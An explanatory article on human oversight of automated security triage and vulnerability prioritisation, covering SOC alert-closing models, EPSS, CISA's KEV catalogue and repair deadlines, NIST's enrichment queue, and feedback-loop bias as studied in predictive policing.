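# Human oversight of automated resource allocation during zero-day attacks and cascading cyber incidents

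## The claim that security automation should assist, not arbitrate

In computer security, human oversight of automated resource allocation is the role people keep in deciding where defensive effort goes when software already does much of the sorting and acting. Security teams use software to rank flaws for repair, close alerts and cut machines off the network, all of which use or withhold scarce resources. This scarcity matters most during a zero-day attack, in which attackers exploit a software flaw before a fix is available, and during a cascading incident, in which a failure or attack spreads from one system to others that depend on it. One view is that software should advise and people should decide during these incidents, while the opposing view is that waiting for a person gives the attacker time.

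Log4Shell shows what defenders run short of during a zero-day attack. It was a flaw in Log4j, free software that records what a program is doing and that developers had built into thousands of other packages. An attacker who could get a certain line of text into a log could make the machine run the attacker's code. The flaw became public on 9 December 2021, a day before the official fix came out, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to study major incidents. Five days after disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 exploitation attempts per second.

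One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours responding to Log4Shell on its own networks, roughly what sixteen people work in a year. Nobody had a list of the products that contained Log4j, so teams had to find it before they could repair anything. Researchers kept discovering further flaws through December, and teams had to decide again which version to install after each new upgrade. The work delayed other jobs, including the response to other vulnerabilities, and contributed to burnout. Some organisations took systems out of service until they could upgrade them. Log4Shell strained all of an incident's response resources, which are analysts' hours, response crews, repair slots and permission to keep a service running.

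The Cyber Safety Review Board also found, somewhat to its surprise, less exploitation than many experts had predicted. Defenders may have wasted effort, or their effort may have worked. Nobody can tell which, because no authoritative source tracked exploitation by region or industry.

### From alert to action

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to attacks. A log-analysis platform collects telemetry, the activity records that computers and networks send to security tools. It compares these records with a baseline of normal activity and with rules for suspicious patterns, and raises an alert when something matches. Other software removes duplicates and groups alerts that seem to belong to one attack. The remaining alerts go into a queue in order of priority. An analyst takes the next alert, looks up the surrounding activity, and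 either closes the alert or escalates it to colleagues for a fuller investigation. Sorting alerts by urgency in this way is called triage. If the attack proves real, the team moves to containment, cutting off a device, account or network segment to stop the attack from spreading.

Software can also carry out that last step. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes "playbooks" that fix in advance how a platform responds to a given event, such as by quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a user's credentials. The guidance says that these platforms "will never replace human incident responders". It also says they are usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team, because a badly configured playbook can treat ordinary behaviour as an attack and disrupt the service.

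Software does so much of this work because of the volume of alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a research survey, cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless alerts produces about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Analysts who face this many false alarms write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely on the tool's own score.

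*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system at Sophos, which runs a SOC for many customers, that closes some alerts before anyone sees them. A model predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, and the system closes the alert if the predicted probability falls below a threshold. The model's main inputs are the ratios of alerts that analysts sent to investigation to alerts they resolved, calculated for each category of alert over the previous day, week and month. Over six months, the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61%. Its false-negative rate, the share of alerts deserving investigation that it wrongly closed, was 1.36%, or less than one alert per customer per week. People choose the threshold, and raising it saves more work but misses more attacks. Because one team serves many customers, the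 system's output also affects how much of the team's time each customer receives.

### Vakulov's argument

In *When AI Algorithms Decide Who Gets Hacked Next*, an article for the trade outlet SecureWorld, Alex Vakulov (2026) objects to leaving that division to software. Security models train on past incidents, analysts' labels and customers' telemetry. Organisations with good logging produce more alerts, which bring more attention from analysts and so more labelled data. Quieter organisations produce little of this data and come to look safe, so the model "learns visibility rather than exposure". His examples of overlooked organisations are small clinics, charities, regional internet providers and organisations in the Global South. He concludes that during zero-day exploitation and cascading incidents "automated systems should assist, not arbitrate", and that removing people from the loop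 locks the bias in.

This is an opinion piece. The passage on emergencies is four sentences long and cites no incident in which software sent help to the wrong place, or in which a person sent it to the right one. Elsewhere Vakulov cites research on bias in machine learning, some of it specific to cybersecurity, where skewed training data and uneven telemetry can lead to systematic misclassification. He does not connect any of it to an actual emergency, and he mentions Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions, only in passing. Patel and Weinbaum, in *When machines judge without knowing*, reach a similar position from the side of governance: the danger comes when augmentation "quietly becomes substitution" and nobody can say who answers for a missed breach. They offer no data either. Still, the argument breaks down into claims that data could settle:

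1. The records that train security software over-represent organisations with good telemetry.
2. Software that ranks by those records sends help to the organisations it has records of, whatever their real exposure.
3. That help produces more records from the same organisations, so later rankings favour them again.
4. People who oversee the software can notice the skew and correct it.
5. They can do so in time to matter during the incident.

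Vakulov states the claims about data and ranking but leaves the two about people unstated, though his conclusion needs them. If overseers cannot see the skew, or see it too late, their presence does not reduce the bias. All five claims are empirical. The conclusion that automation should assist rather than arbitrate also requires a value judgement, that fairer protection is worth some delay, and a standard for who ought to come first. For example, a hospital with little telemetry and a bank with a great deal may face the same flaw at the same time. Better data would show how exposed each is, but not which matters more.

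**Uneven telemetry.** An independent count of break-ins by region, sector and size would refute this claim if it matched the distribution of the training records. No such count existed for Log4Shell. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that many organisations collected no information on exploitation, and reporting was largely voluntary. Many could not tell attackers' scans from researchers' scans. The records were therefore patchy, but this doesn't show which way they were skewed, and Vakulov gives no figures for the groups he lists. Gaps also occur within a single organisation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a platform that receives logs from 10 of 12 directory servers and so misses whatever happens on the other two.

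**Help follows visibility.** Vakulov himself proposes a good test, which is to replay the same attack against a richly instrumented organisation and a sparsely instrumented one and compare the responses. Equal treatment would refute the claim that better-instrumented organisations get more help. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest experiment to this. AI agents that could search the surrounding logs were given 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, 225 of them attack-related. Five standard designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. In investigations where the searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents often treated an empty result as a reason to close the case, although it shows only that one search found nothing.

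This is Vakulov's error of taking silence for safety, on a small scale. However, the experiment concerns silence within one organisation's logs and does not compare organisations. Its attack alerts also cover a narrow range, since 220 of the 225 came from two rules that fire on web-server errors. The remedy was more software, which complicates the case against automation. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it, and a third requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. Misses fell to 3.1%, but more alerts went to analysts, 18.4% compared with 8.5% to 14.0% under the standard designs.

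The Sophos model has a similar weakness. When a category of alert is new to a customer, its investigation rate defaults to zero, the same value as for a category that analysts always dismiss. Other inputs, such as the time since the category last appeared, partly address this because they can help the model distinguish the two. Turcotte and colleagues also found that a customer's own history influenced the predictions more than the pooled history of all customers, which limits how far noisy customers can distort predictions for quiet ones.

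A feedback loop is a process in which a system's decisions shape the data that guide its later decisions. Research on predictive policing has worked out the mathematics of such loops. Vakulov's version would be wrong if quiet organisations' share of the training data held steady from one retraining to the next. Sophos's engineers guard against the risk by leaving out of the training data any alerts that the system closed. They also send analysts a sample of alerts that the system would otherwise have closed, drawn from every category of alert. The sample supplies new human labels and is the source of the 1.36% figure. These measures address the direct loop, in which a model trains on its own output, but they cannot help an organisation whose computers send no telemetry, because there are no alerts to sample.

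An experimenter could test whether analysts notice and correct errors by giving them a ranking with a known distortion. If they accept the ranking, or add errors of their own, the case for oversight weakens. The evidence from Sophos is mixed. The sampling works because people check the sample. But most of the wrongly closed alerts did no lasting harm, because the same attack set off other alerts that the system handled correctly. In the two cases where this backup failed, the cause was analysts' own mislabelling. A model that imitates analysts also copies their mistakes. Turcotte and colleagues add that the risk of mislabelling grows with the number of alerts, which is a bad sign for an emergency.

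This claim fails wherever the harm is complete before a person can act, so whether it holds depends on what is being allocated. Triaging an alert at Sophos typically took between 1 and 16 minutes, while the model returned a score in about three seconds. During Log4Shell, one company saw scanning for the flaw surge within two hours of publication, but repairs went on for weeks and months, so a person had time to review their order repeatedly. Isolating a machine while an intruder moves through the network leaves less time for review, and there the Australian Cyber Security Centre credits automated response with matching the speed of attackers who automate. "Zero-day exploitation" covers both cases, and a rule that suits one may be wrong for the other.

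### Assisting, arbitrating and the loop

Software assists when a person decides the allocation, and it arbitrates when its output takes effect without a person's decision. For example, when a laptop shows signs of infection, software with a human in the loop recommends isolating it and acts only after an analyst approves. With a human on the loop, the software isolates the laptop at once, within limits people have set, while an analyst watches and can reconnect it. With the human out of the loop, the software isolates the laptop and nobody is in a position to intervene.

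Vakulov does not distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves each action beforehand, and a human on the loop, who can undo it afterwards. In the passage's heading, Vakulov calls a human in the loop "mandatory", but in the text asks only that black-box models not control resources "without human oversight", which an analyst on the loop would satisfy. Prior approval delays every action, whereas a power to undo takes time only when something has gone wrong. However, that power protects people only if undoing is quick.

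The field also uses "human in the loop" loosely. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) applies the term wherever a person can veto, even in a later review. By that standard, XBOW, a tool for finding security flaws that its maker advertised as fully autonomous, had humans in the loop because staff reviewed its reports before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches worries that buyers who believe the advertising will reduce oversight when they most need it. The narrower sense is more useful in emergencies because it distinguishes a check that can prevent a mistaken isolation from one that can only reverse it.

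Sophos's system arbitrates when it closes an alert. A ranked list can have the same effect, even though it closes nothing and isolates nothing. Suppose a SOC has five analysts on an eight-hour shift and each alert takes fifteen minutes. They can deal with 160 alerts. If 1,000 arrive and the analysts work down the list from the top, nobody makes a decision about the other 840. An alert from a small clinic, ranked 400th because the clinic has little history, gets no human decision, just like one that the software closed. Ndichu and colleagues call the share of alerts on which no one makes a decision the uninvestigated rate, which is 84% in this example. The real figure can also be high. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of all alerts. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on AI triage, points to the breach at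 the US retailer Target, where a vendor's tool had raised alerts that went unnoticed amid the noise.

If a zero-day triples the volume to 3,000 alerts, the same analysts still read only 160, the uninvestigated rate rises to about 95%, and the software's ordering determines nearly all of what gets read. This happens without anyone changing a setting, and a person still formally makes every decision. The team could reserve 16 of its 160 places for alerts drawn at random from further down the ranking, much as Sophos samples its closures. Each of those lower alerts would then have about a 0.6% chance of being read. Over several shifts, that may be enough to reveal that the ranking is skewed, but almost certainly too late to help the clinic.

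## How EPSS, KEV and NIST rank vulnerabilities for repair

Like the analysts who had room for 160 of 1,000 alerts, teams that repair vulnerabilities have more work than they can handle, but their shortage lasts all year. A vulnerability that becomes public normally receives a CVE, a numbered entry in a public list. Abdullahi reported in mid-November that the year's count had passed 100,000 (*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Companies fix about 16% of their vulnerabilities in a month because patches are expensive to test and install, according to *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2025), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The paper also cites a study that found attackers had exploited only 5% of known vulnerabilities. A team that could identify that 5% in advance would have more than enough capacity to fix them.

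Organizations have traditionally chosen which vulnerabilities to repair first by severity. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates from 0 to 10 how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage would follow, but not how likely an attack is. Repairing every flaw rated 7.0 or higher can mean repairing more than half of all published vulnerabilities, according to Empirical Security (2026), which has an interest in the comparison because it trains the main alternative to CVSS.

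That alternative is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses machine learning to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. Many teams also consult the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws with evidence of exploitation. NIST has its own queue for deciding which CVEs its staff analyse first for the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). A statistical model produces EPSS scores, but people decide what enters KEV and wrote the rule for NIST's queue.

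### EPSS and the sensors behind it

FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes EPSS scores daily for free. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes version 3, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction. The model uses 1,477 variables for each CVE. Of these, 1,096 identify the vendor, 188 identify the type of programming weakness, and 147 mark key phrases in the description, such as "remote attacker". Another 32 come from the CVSS assessment and the CVE's list of references. The last 14 cover published exploit code, attack tools that can scan for the flaw, mentions on Twitter, appearances on lists such as KEV, and the number of days since publication.

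The model learns which of these variables matter from past examples of exploitation. For version 3, these came from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation, which run intrusion detectors and honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers) around the world. F5 Labs, which later became a supplier, also lists Cisco as one. Each CVE is labelled 1 for every day on which any supplier reported an attempt to exploit it, and 0 for every other day. From July 2016 to December 2022, the suppliers reported attempts against 12,243 CVEs, or 6.4% of those published. The model estimates the probability of at least one such report in the next 30 days, a window its designers chose to match most companies' patching cycles.

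"Exploitation" in EPSS therefore means that a sensor recognised an attempt. Most sensors compare traffic with signatures of known attacks, so they cannot recognise a new attack until somebody writes a signature for it. Jacobs and colleagues warn that data pooled from several suppliers may still cover some types of vulnerability better than others. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) likewise describes the score as biased towards CVEs that detectors commonly pick up.

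Attacks on few organisations are the hardest to detect. According to Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited CVEs never appear in more than 0.02% of organisations, or one in 5,000. An attack on so few targets enters the training data only if one of them has a sensor or the attacker also targets a decoy. For vulnerabilities, this supports Vakulov's claim about uneven telemetry, but it does not show which kinds of organisation are worse off as a result.

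Empirical Security announced version 5 of EPSS on 13 May 2026, and FIRST began publishing its scores on 15 June. The builders added data feeds and improved both the way the model ranks flaws and the software that finds and classifies published exploit code. They also improved the calibration, so that about 10% of the flaws scored at 10% should turn out to be exploited. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a test of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect model would score 1.0 and a random guess about 0.025, since attackers exploit roughly one published flaw in 40. On the same data from 4 May, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, which is 23% higher. The target is still observed exploitation, so correct predictions of attacks that the sensors missed do not improve a model's result. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that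 FIRST does not share the underlying data, model or source code, which limits how much further outsiders can check.

### Efficiency and coverage

The two standard measures for judging a ranking are efficiency and coverage. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines efficiency as the proportion of prioritised vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, which is the same as precision. Coverage is the proportion of exploited vulnerabilities that the method prioritises. A team can usually raise coverage by lowering its threshold, but it then has more vulnerabilities to repair, and attackers exploit a smaller share of them.

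Suppose sensors detect exploitation of 60 CVEs in a set of 1,000. A threshold flags 100 CVEs, including 42 of the 60. Efficiency is 42/100, or 42%, and coverage is 42/60, or 70%. If attackers also exploited 20 CVEs that the sensors did not detect and the threshold did not flag, true coverage is 42/80, or 52.5%. Efficiency is still 42%, and the team has no sign that true coverage is below 70%.

The measured coverage of 70% would be right only if the threshold had also flagged 14 of the 20 undetected cases, which is unlikely because the model learned from cases that sensors detected. The 20 cases also return to the training data labelled as unexploited, which can reinforce the model's tendency to miss similar cases.

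Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared EPSS with CVSS under a fixed budget. They took 38,368 CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025, reconstructed the scores each had 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% (1,919 CVEs) under each system. Of the 40 flaws that CISA added to KEV in the following 180 days, the EPSS selection included 16 and the CVSS selection included 5. A team following EPSS would have examined about 120 flaws for each one that later entered KEV, compared with 384 under CVSS.

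Both efficiencies are below 1%, partly because KEV is a far narrower target than the one EPSS is designed to predict. EPSS's sensors detect evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 CVEs every month (Jacobs, 2025, *Introducing EPSS Version 4*), whereas CISA added only 245 entries to KEV in all of 2025.

The CVSS list also depended heavily on a tie-breaking rule unrelated to severity. Of its 1,919 places, 1,678 went to CVEs that scored 9.8, and more CVEs had that score than could fit. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled these places in order of publication. The best possible choice among the tied CVEs would have raised the CVSS catch from 5 to 9, still well short of 16. A team that ranks by severity therefore leaves most of its list to a tie-breaking rule, which may just be a spreadsheet's default sort order.

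The result was different for CVEs published from January to March 2026. CVSS caught 4 of the 11 that were later added to KEV, and EPSS caught 3. CVSS could have caught anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on how ties were broken, and eleven cases are too few to show that EPSS had lost its advantage. Both tests used version 4.

The defence of EPSS is that teams that cannot repair everything must rank vulnerabilities somehow, so it should be compared with the ranking they would otherwise use. Jacobs and colleagues calculated that patching critical vulnerabilities with version 3 could take one-eighth of the effort of a comparable CVSS strategy. The 2025 result also favours EPSS, and it comes from researchers outside the project who used an outcome that the EPSS developers did not choose. EPSS therefore does have an advantage over severity scores, though its size varies. Even so, 21 of the 40 later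 KEV entries in 2025 were on neither list.

Combining systems does not easily fill that gap, because they rank different vulnerabilities as urgent. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) cites a comparison of four systems on 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, in which only five appeared in every system's top 100.

### Flaws that EPSS scores late or not at all

A zero-day often has no CVE number when attackers start using it, and EPSS can no longer score a flaw without one. The first version was a formula with 16 variables that a team could run in a spreadsheet, so anyone who knew about an unpublished flaw could enter its characteristics and get a score. Since version 2, a central service has collected data from many suppliers and matched it to flaws by CVE number. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up the ability to score zero-days in exchange for a more complex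 model with daily updates.

The gap can persist after a flaw becomes public. An organisation may reserve a CVE number, publish an advisory and ship a fix without completing the CVE's public record, so tools that read the CVE list miss the flaw. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 such cases on 5 October 2026, some with exploits in circulation.

Even a flaw with a CVE may get a high score too late. According to BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 29% of known exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day of public disclosure. Any forecast made after publication would have come after those attacks began. In Martinuz and Ceravolo's data, 92 of the 2025 CVEs were already in KEV 30 days after publication, and CISA added another 40 in the next 180 days. Their test covers only those 40, so it leaves out the fastest-moving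 cases, which matter most in an emergency.

In *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, Parla (2024) examined the EPSS scores of exploited flaws before CISA listed them. The study covered listings from March 2023 to July 2024, when EPSS version 3 was in use. Of 57 recent flaws with CVSS scores of 9.0 or more, 42 had consistently low EPSS scores before listing, mostly below 10%. Six more had scores around 36% that jumped the day after listing. Because KEV listing is one of the model's inputs, some of that jump may reflect CISA's decision. Just before listing, more than two-thirds of all 250 flaws listed in the period scored below 36%, the threshold that Jacobs and colleagues had used.

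The pattern continued under later versions of EPSS. SCADA StrangeLove (2025), a security blog, checked the 245 KEV additions of 2025 and found that only about 83% had any EPSS score when a team would have needed one. Patching everything scored at 1% or higher would have caught about a third of the additions, and a 10% threshold would have caught about a fifth. In *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, Nucleus Security, which sells vulnerability-management software, says scores lag because they rise when many people are discussing a flaw and writing exploits for it. In its sample, 21 flaws reached that point only after they were listed in KEV.

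A vulnerability's EPSS score can change for reasons unrelated to the danger it poses, as Log4Shell's did. Parla recounts an analysis of EPSS version 2 in which the score first jumped after the release of an attack module for Metasploit, a penetration-testing tool, rather than after any observed exploitation. The score fell by more than 30 points when the module disappeared from public view and recovered about 25 days later when the module returned. The vulnerability had not changed during that time, and new variants of the exploit kept appearing.

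These studies start from flaws that attackers exploited, so they measure coverage but not how many harmless flaws a lower threshold would add to the queue. If the scores are accurate, attackers will still exploit some of the flaws scored at 2%, so a low score is not in itself an error. The score also sometimes rises before CISA lists a flaw. One flaw published on 19 December 2025 scored 0.035 after a week and 0.638 after 30 days, more than seven weeks before CISA listed it. EPSS is therefore useful for working through a backlog, where scores have time to develop, but it is a poor guide to the first days of a zero-day attack.

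In *Human-AI Collaboration for Cyber Risk Triage*, a 2026 paper for the Americas Conference on Information Systems (AMCIS), Norris, Bhatt and Wu looked for the point at which automated ranking becomes unreliable and human judgement should take over. They used KEV and EPSS data in a ranking model whose workings people can inspect. The model concentrated most of the real risk in a small subset of vulnerabilities, but its recommendations became unstable for flaws with middling probabilities. Norris and colleagues propose that software handle the clear cases and send the unstable ones to analysts.

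This would direct analysts to the flaws for which the model's predictions are least certain. But most of Parla's 42 flaws had scores below 10%, so such a system could easily treat them as clear cases and never show them to anyone. A new flaw's low score often reflects a lack of evidence, so analysts would need to see some very recent flaws whatever their scores. The proposal also assumes that analysts assess flaws with middling scores more accurately than the model does, which a calibration analysis cannot establish.

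### Deadlines from a decision tree

KEV depends on people from the start. CISA (2026) accepts nominations from the public, and a flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, evidence of exploitation and clear guidance on mitigation. Like EPSS, the catalogue therefore excludes flaws without a CVE, and a zero-day with no fix can enter only if there is another mitigation to recommend. runZero's *KEVology* stresses that CISA intends the list for setting priorities, not as a full inventory of exploited flaws.

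Manual work also causes delay. Staff typically publish updates on US working days, so a flaw that attackers exploit over a weekend can wait two or three days for its entry, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*.

Listing has legal consequences for US civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalogue, required them to repair listed flaws by set dates. These were usually two or three weeks away and occasionally one or three days, for reasons that runZero found "a little mysterious". On 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive that makes the logic explicit. Under CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on the answers to four questions:

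- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can people outside the organisation reach the affected machine over a public network?
- Can attackers automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attack give them total or only partial control?

CISA publishes whether each CVE is in KEV, whether attacks on it can be automated, and how much control an attacker would gain. Each agency has to assess exposure itself, because only the agency knows where its machines are.

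The method is a form of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which people write a decision tree that leads from a few answers to an action. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out all 16 combinations:

| | Automatable, total control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, partial control |
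|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 14 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, not exposed | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

The forensic check is a search for signs that attackers got in before the repair. EPSS would give each of these flaws a probability and leave the team to choose a threshold. The decision tree already includes a deadline for each set of answers, and anyone can trace a deadline back to its answers and dispute either one.

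The tree also depends less than EPSS on recorded attacks. Agencies have three days to fix an automatable flaw that gives attackers total control of an exposed machine, even if nobody has reported exploitation. This matters for organisations that suffer unrecorded attacks, but somebody still has to answer the tree's questions correctly. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, warns that the information on automation and control may be incomplete or hard to verify. It also says the directive does not address flaws that attackers exploit before KEV listing or flaws without a patch. The three-day deadline partly covers flaws not yet listed in KEV, but an agency cannot meet a deadline by patching if no patch exists.

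Agencies can sometimes change a repair deadline by reconfiguring the affected machine. Suppose an exposed server has a KEV-listed flaw that gives attackers total control but that they cannot exploit automatically. The agency has three days to repair it and must carry out the forensic check. If staff take the server off the public internet, the deadline in the table becomes 14 days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* confirms that CISA intends deadlines to change in this way. The agency gives its repair crew more time by interrupting a service, but the public's need for that service is not a factor in the tree.

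If the hospital and the bank had the same flaw on exposed machines, the tree would give both the same deadline. Neither the bank's richer telemetry nor the hospital's patients would put one ahead of the other.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, which Wiley Rein's lawyers call "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". CISA's accompanying guidance recommends that agencies identify the most urgent cases within two hours of a KEV listing, preserve evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, and finish a forensic report within 72 hours. Several such listings in one week would compete for the same crews. CISA is already setting short deadlines. On Tuesday 27 October, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an order about flaws in PHP, the software behind many websites, while the extent of successful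 attacks was still unclear.

### What NIST analyses first

A new CVE often contains little more than a description. NIST's staff then add a severity score, the type of weakness and a machine-readable list of affected products, which security tools can match against an organisation's own software. NIST calls this enrichment and once aimed to do it for every CVE. CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and those in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. NIST enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still fell behind (NIST, 2026). At that pace it would cover less than half of the 2026 total.

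Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to enriching three groups of flaws, according to its *CVEs and the NVD Process*. The first is flaws in KEV, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day of their listing. The other two are flaws in software that the federal government uses and flaws in "critical software" as defined in a US executive order. That definition includes software that runs with elevated privileges, has privileged access to networks, or controls access to data or industrial equipment.

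All other CVEs still appear in the database, but with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog of unenriched CVEs published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has supplied one.

This order also affects EPSS. In version 3, 1,299 of the 1,477 inputs (88%) were vendor, weakness and CVSS variables from the NVD. If a lowest-priority CVE lacks these details and no other source fills them in, a model built this way has less information for scoring it. The effect on scores may be small relative to the number of missing inputs, since a few variables about exploit code can matter more than hundreds about vendors, as Log4Shell's 30-point drop showed.

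Listing a CVE in KEV shortens its repair deadline, moves it to the front of NIST's queue and supplies an input to EPSS. An attack that nobody reports to CISA has none of these effects, so the victims least able to detect and report attacks have the least influence on all three rankings.

NIST says it chose this order because the prioritised groups generally carry more systemic risk, meaning risk that spreads widely. Addressing that risk first is a reasonable aim for a public body with too few analysts, and much of the critical software in the third group runs far outside government. The rule still favours software that the US government uses, even though people wrote it without using a model trained on skewed telemetry. Bishop Fox, a security-testing firm that has long triaged in a similar way, describes the approach as "prioritizing government systems first". If only small clinics abroad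 use an appointment-booking program and it does not count as critical software, a flaw in it has the lowest priority until the flaw enters KEV or someone asks for an exception.

NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws. Anyone can email the NVD team to request enrichment of a particular CVE, and staff will review the request and schedule the work "as resources allow", but NIST has not promised any fixed share of its analysts' time to such requests. The sender must also have noticed the flaw, understand what the missing details would change and have time to write, so a clinic without security staff is unlikely to send a request. Because the criteria are public, outsiders can also argue for changing them. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NIST invited public input in August 2026 on modernising the database for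 AI.

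## Predictive policing and the persistence of bias in past records

When no sensor detects attacks on a flaw, EPSS trains on that flaw as if nobody had attacked it. Researchers have studied this kind of feedback loop more closely in policing than in computer security. Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, so that police can patrol there. A police force, like a SOC, has too few people to look everywhere, and its records depend partly on where it looked before.

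The best-known system was PredPol, which used a model adapted from earthquake research. Each area has a background rate of crime, and each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for that area, just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, and PredPol's founders described it as race-neutral.

### The Oakland simulation

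Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. To judge the result against an estimate of drug crime that did not come from the police, they combined a national health survey on drug use with a synthetic population (simulated residents matching the city's demographics). By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

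The algorithm made a forecast for every day of 2011, and Lum and Isaac counted how often it flagged each square of a city grid for extra patrols. It mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

So far the simulation had no feedback loop, because the forecasts did not affect the crime records. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in those places. Because the 20% was an assumption, this run shows how a loop could form but not how strong it would be in a real city.

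Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests, and that people do not always take drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession. The estimate of drug use by home address is still rough, but the feedback loop does not depend on it, because the extra crimes police find in targeted places would distort even records that began as a fair sample.

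Oakland's police turned down PredPol's software, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, and nearby Richmond and Milpitas ended their dealings with the company. In Los Angeles, the earliest adopter, the police department's inspector general reported in 2019 that any effect on crime was unclear, and the department dropped PredPol in 2020, citing its budget, according to a WIRED report reproduced in TGN's Newsletter. The company, by then renamed Geolitica, was due to close at the end of 2023, and The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that another police-technology firm had hired its engineers. Forecasting continues in other forms. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes US Border Patrol software that searches licence-plate records for "suspicious" driving patterns and flags vehicles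 for officers to stop.

### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simplified model with one officer and two districts. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. A district's chance of a visit therefore equals its share of past records, and a district that nobody visits adds no records. The model assumes that a visiting officer finds crime at the district's true rate, which is a generous assumption about the police.

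Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district, but A starts with 80 records and B with 20. In 1,000 visits split in the same proportion, the officer goes to A 800 times and finds 80 crimes, and goes to B 200 times and finds 20. The urn now holds twice as many records, 160 for A and 40 for B, but the split is still 80 to 20. The new records seem to confirm the old ones even though the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district.

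Ensign and colleagues show that district A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the districts' starting record counts. With 80 records in A and 20 in the other district, A's average share is 80% and the standard deviation is about 4 percentage points, so A will almost certainly receive well over half the patrols indefinitely. With one record each, every long-run share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so two identical districts with no initial bias could settle at a 90-10 split because of a few early finds.

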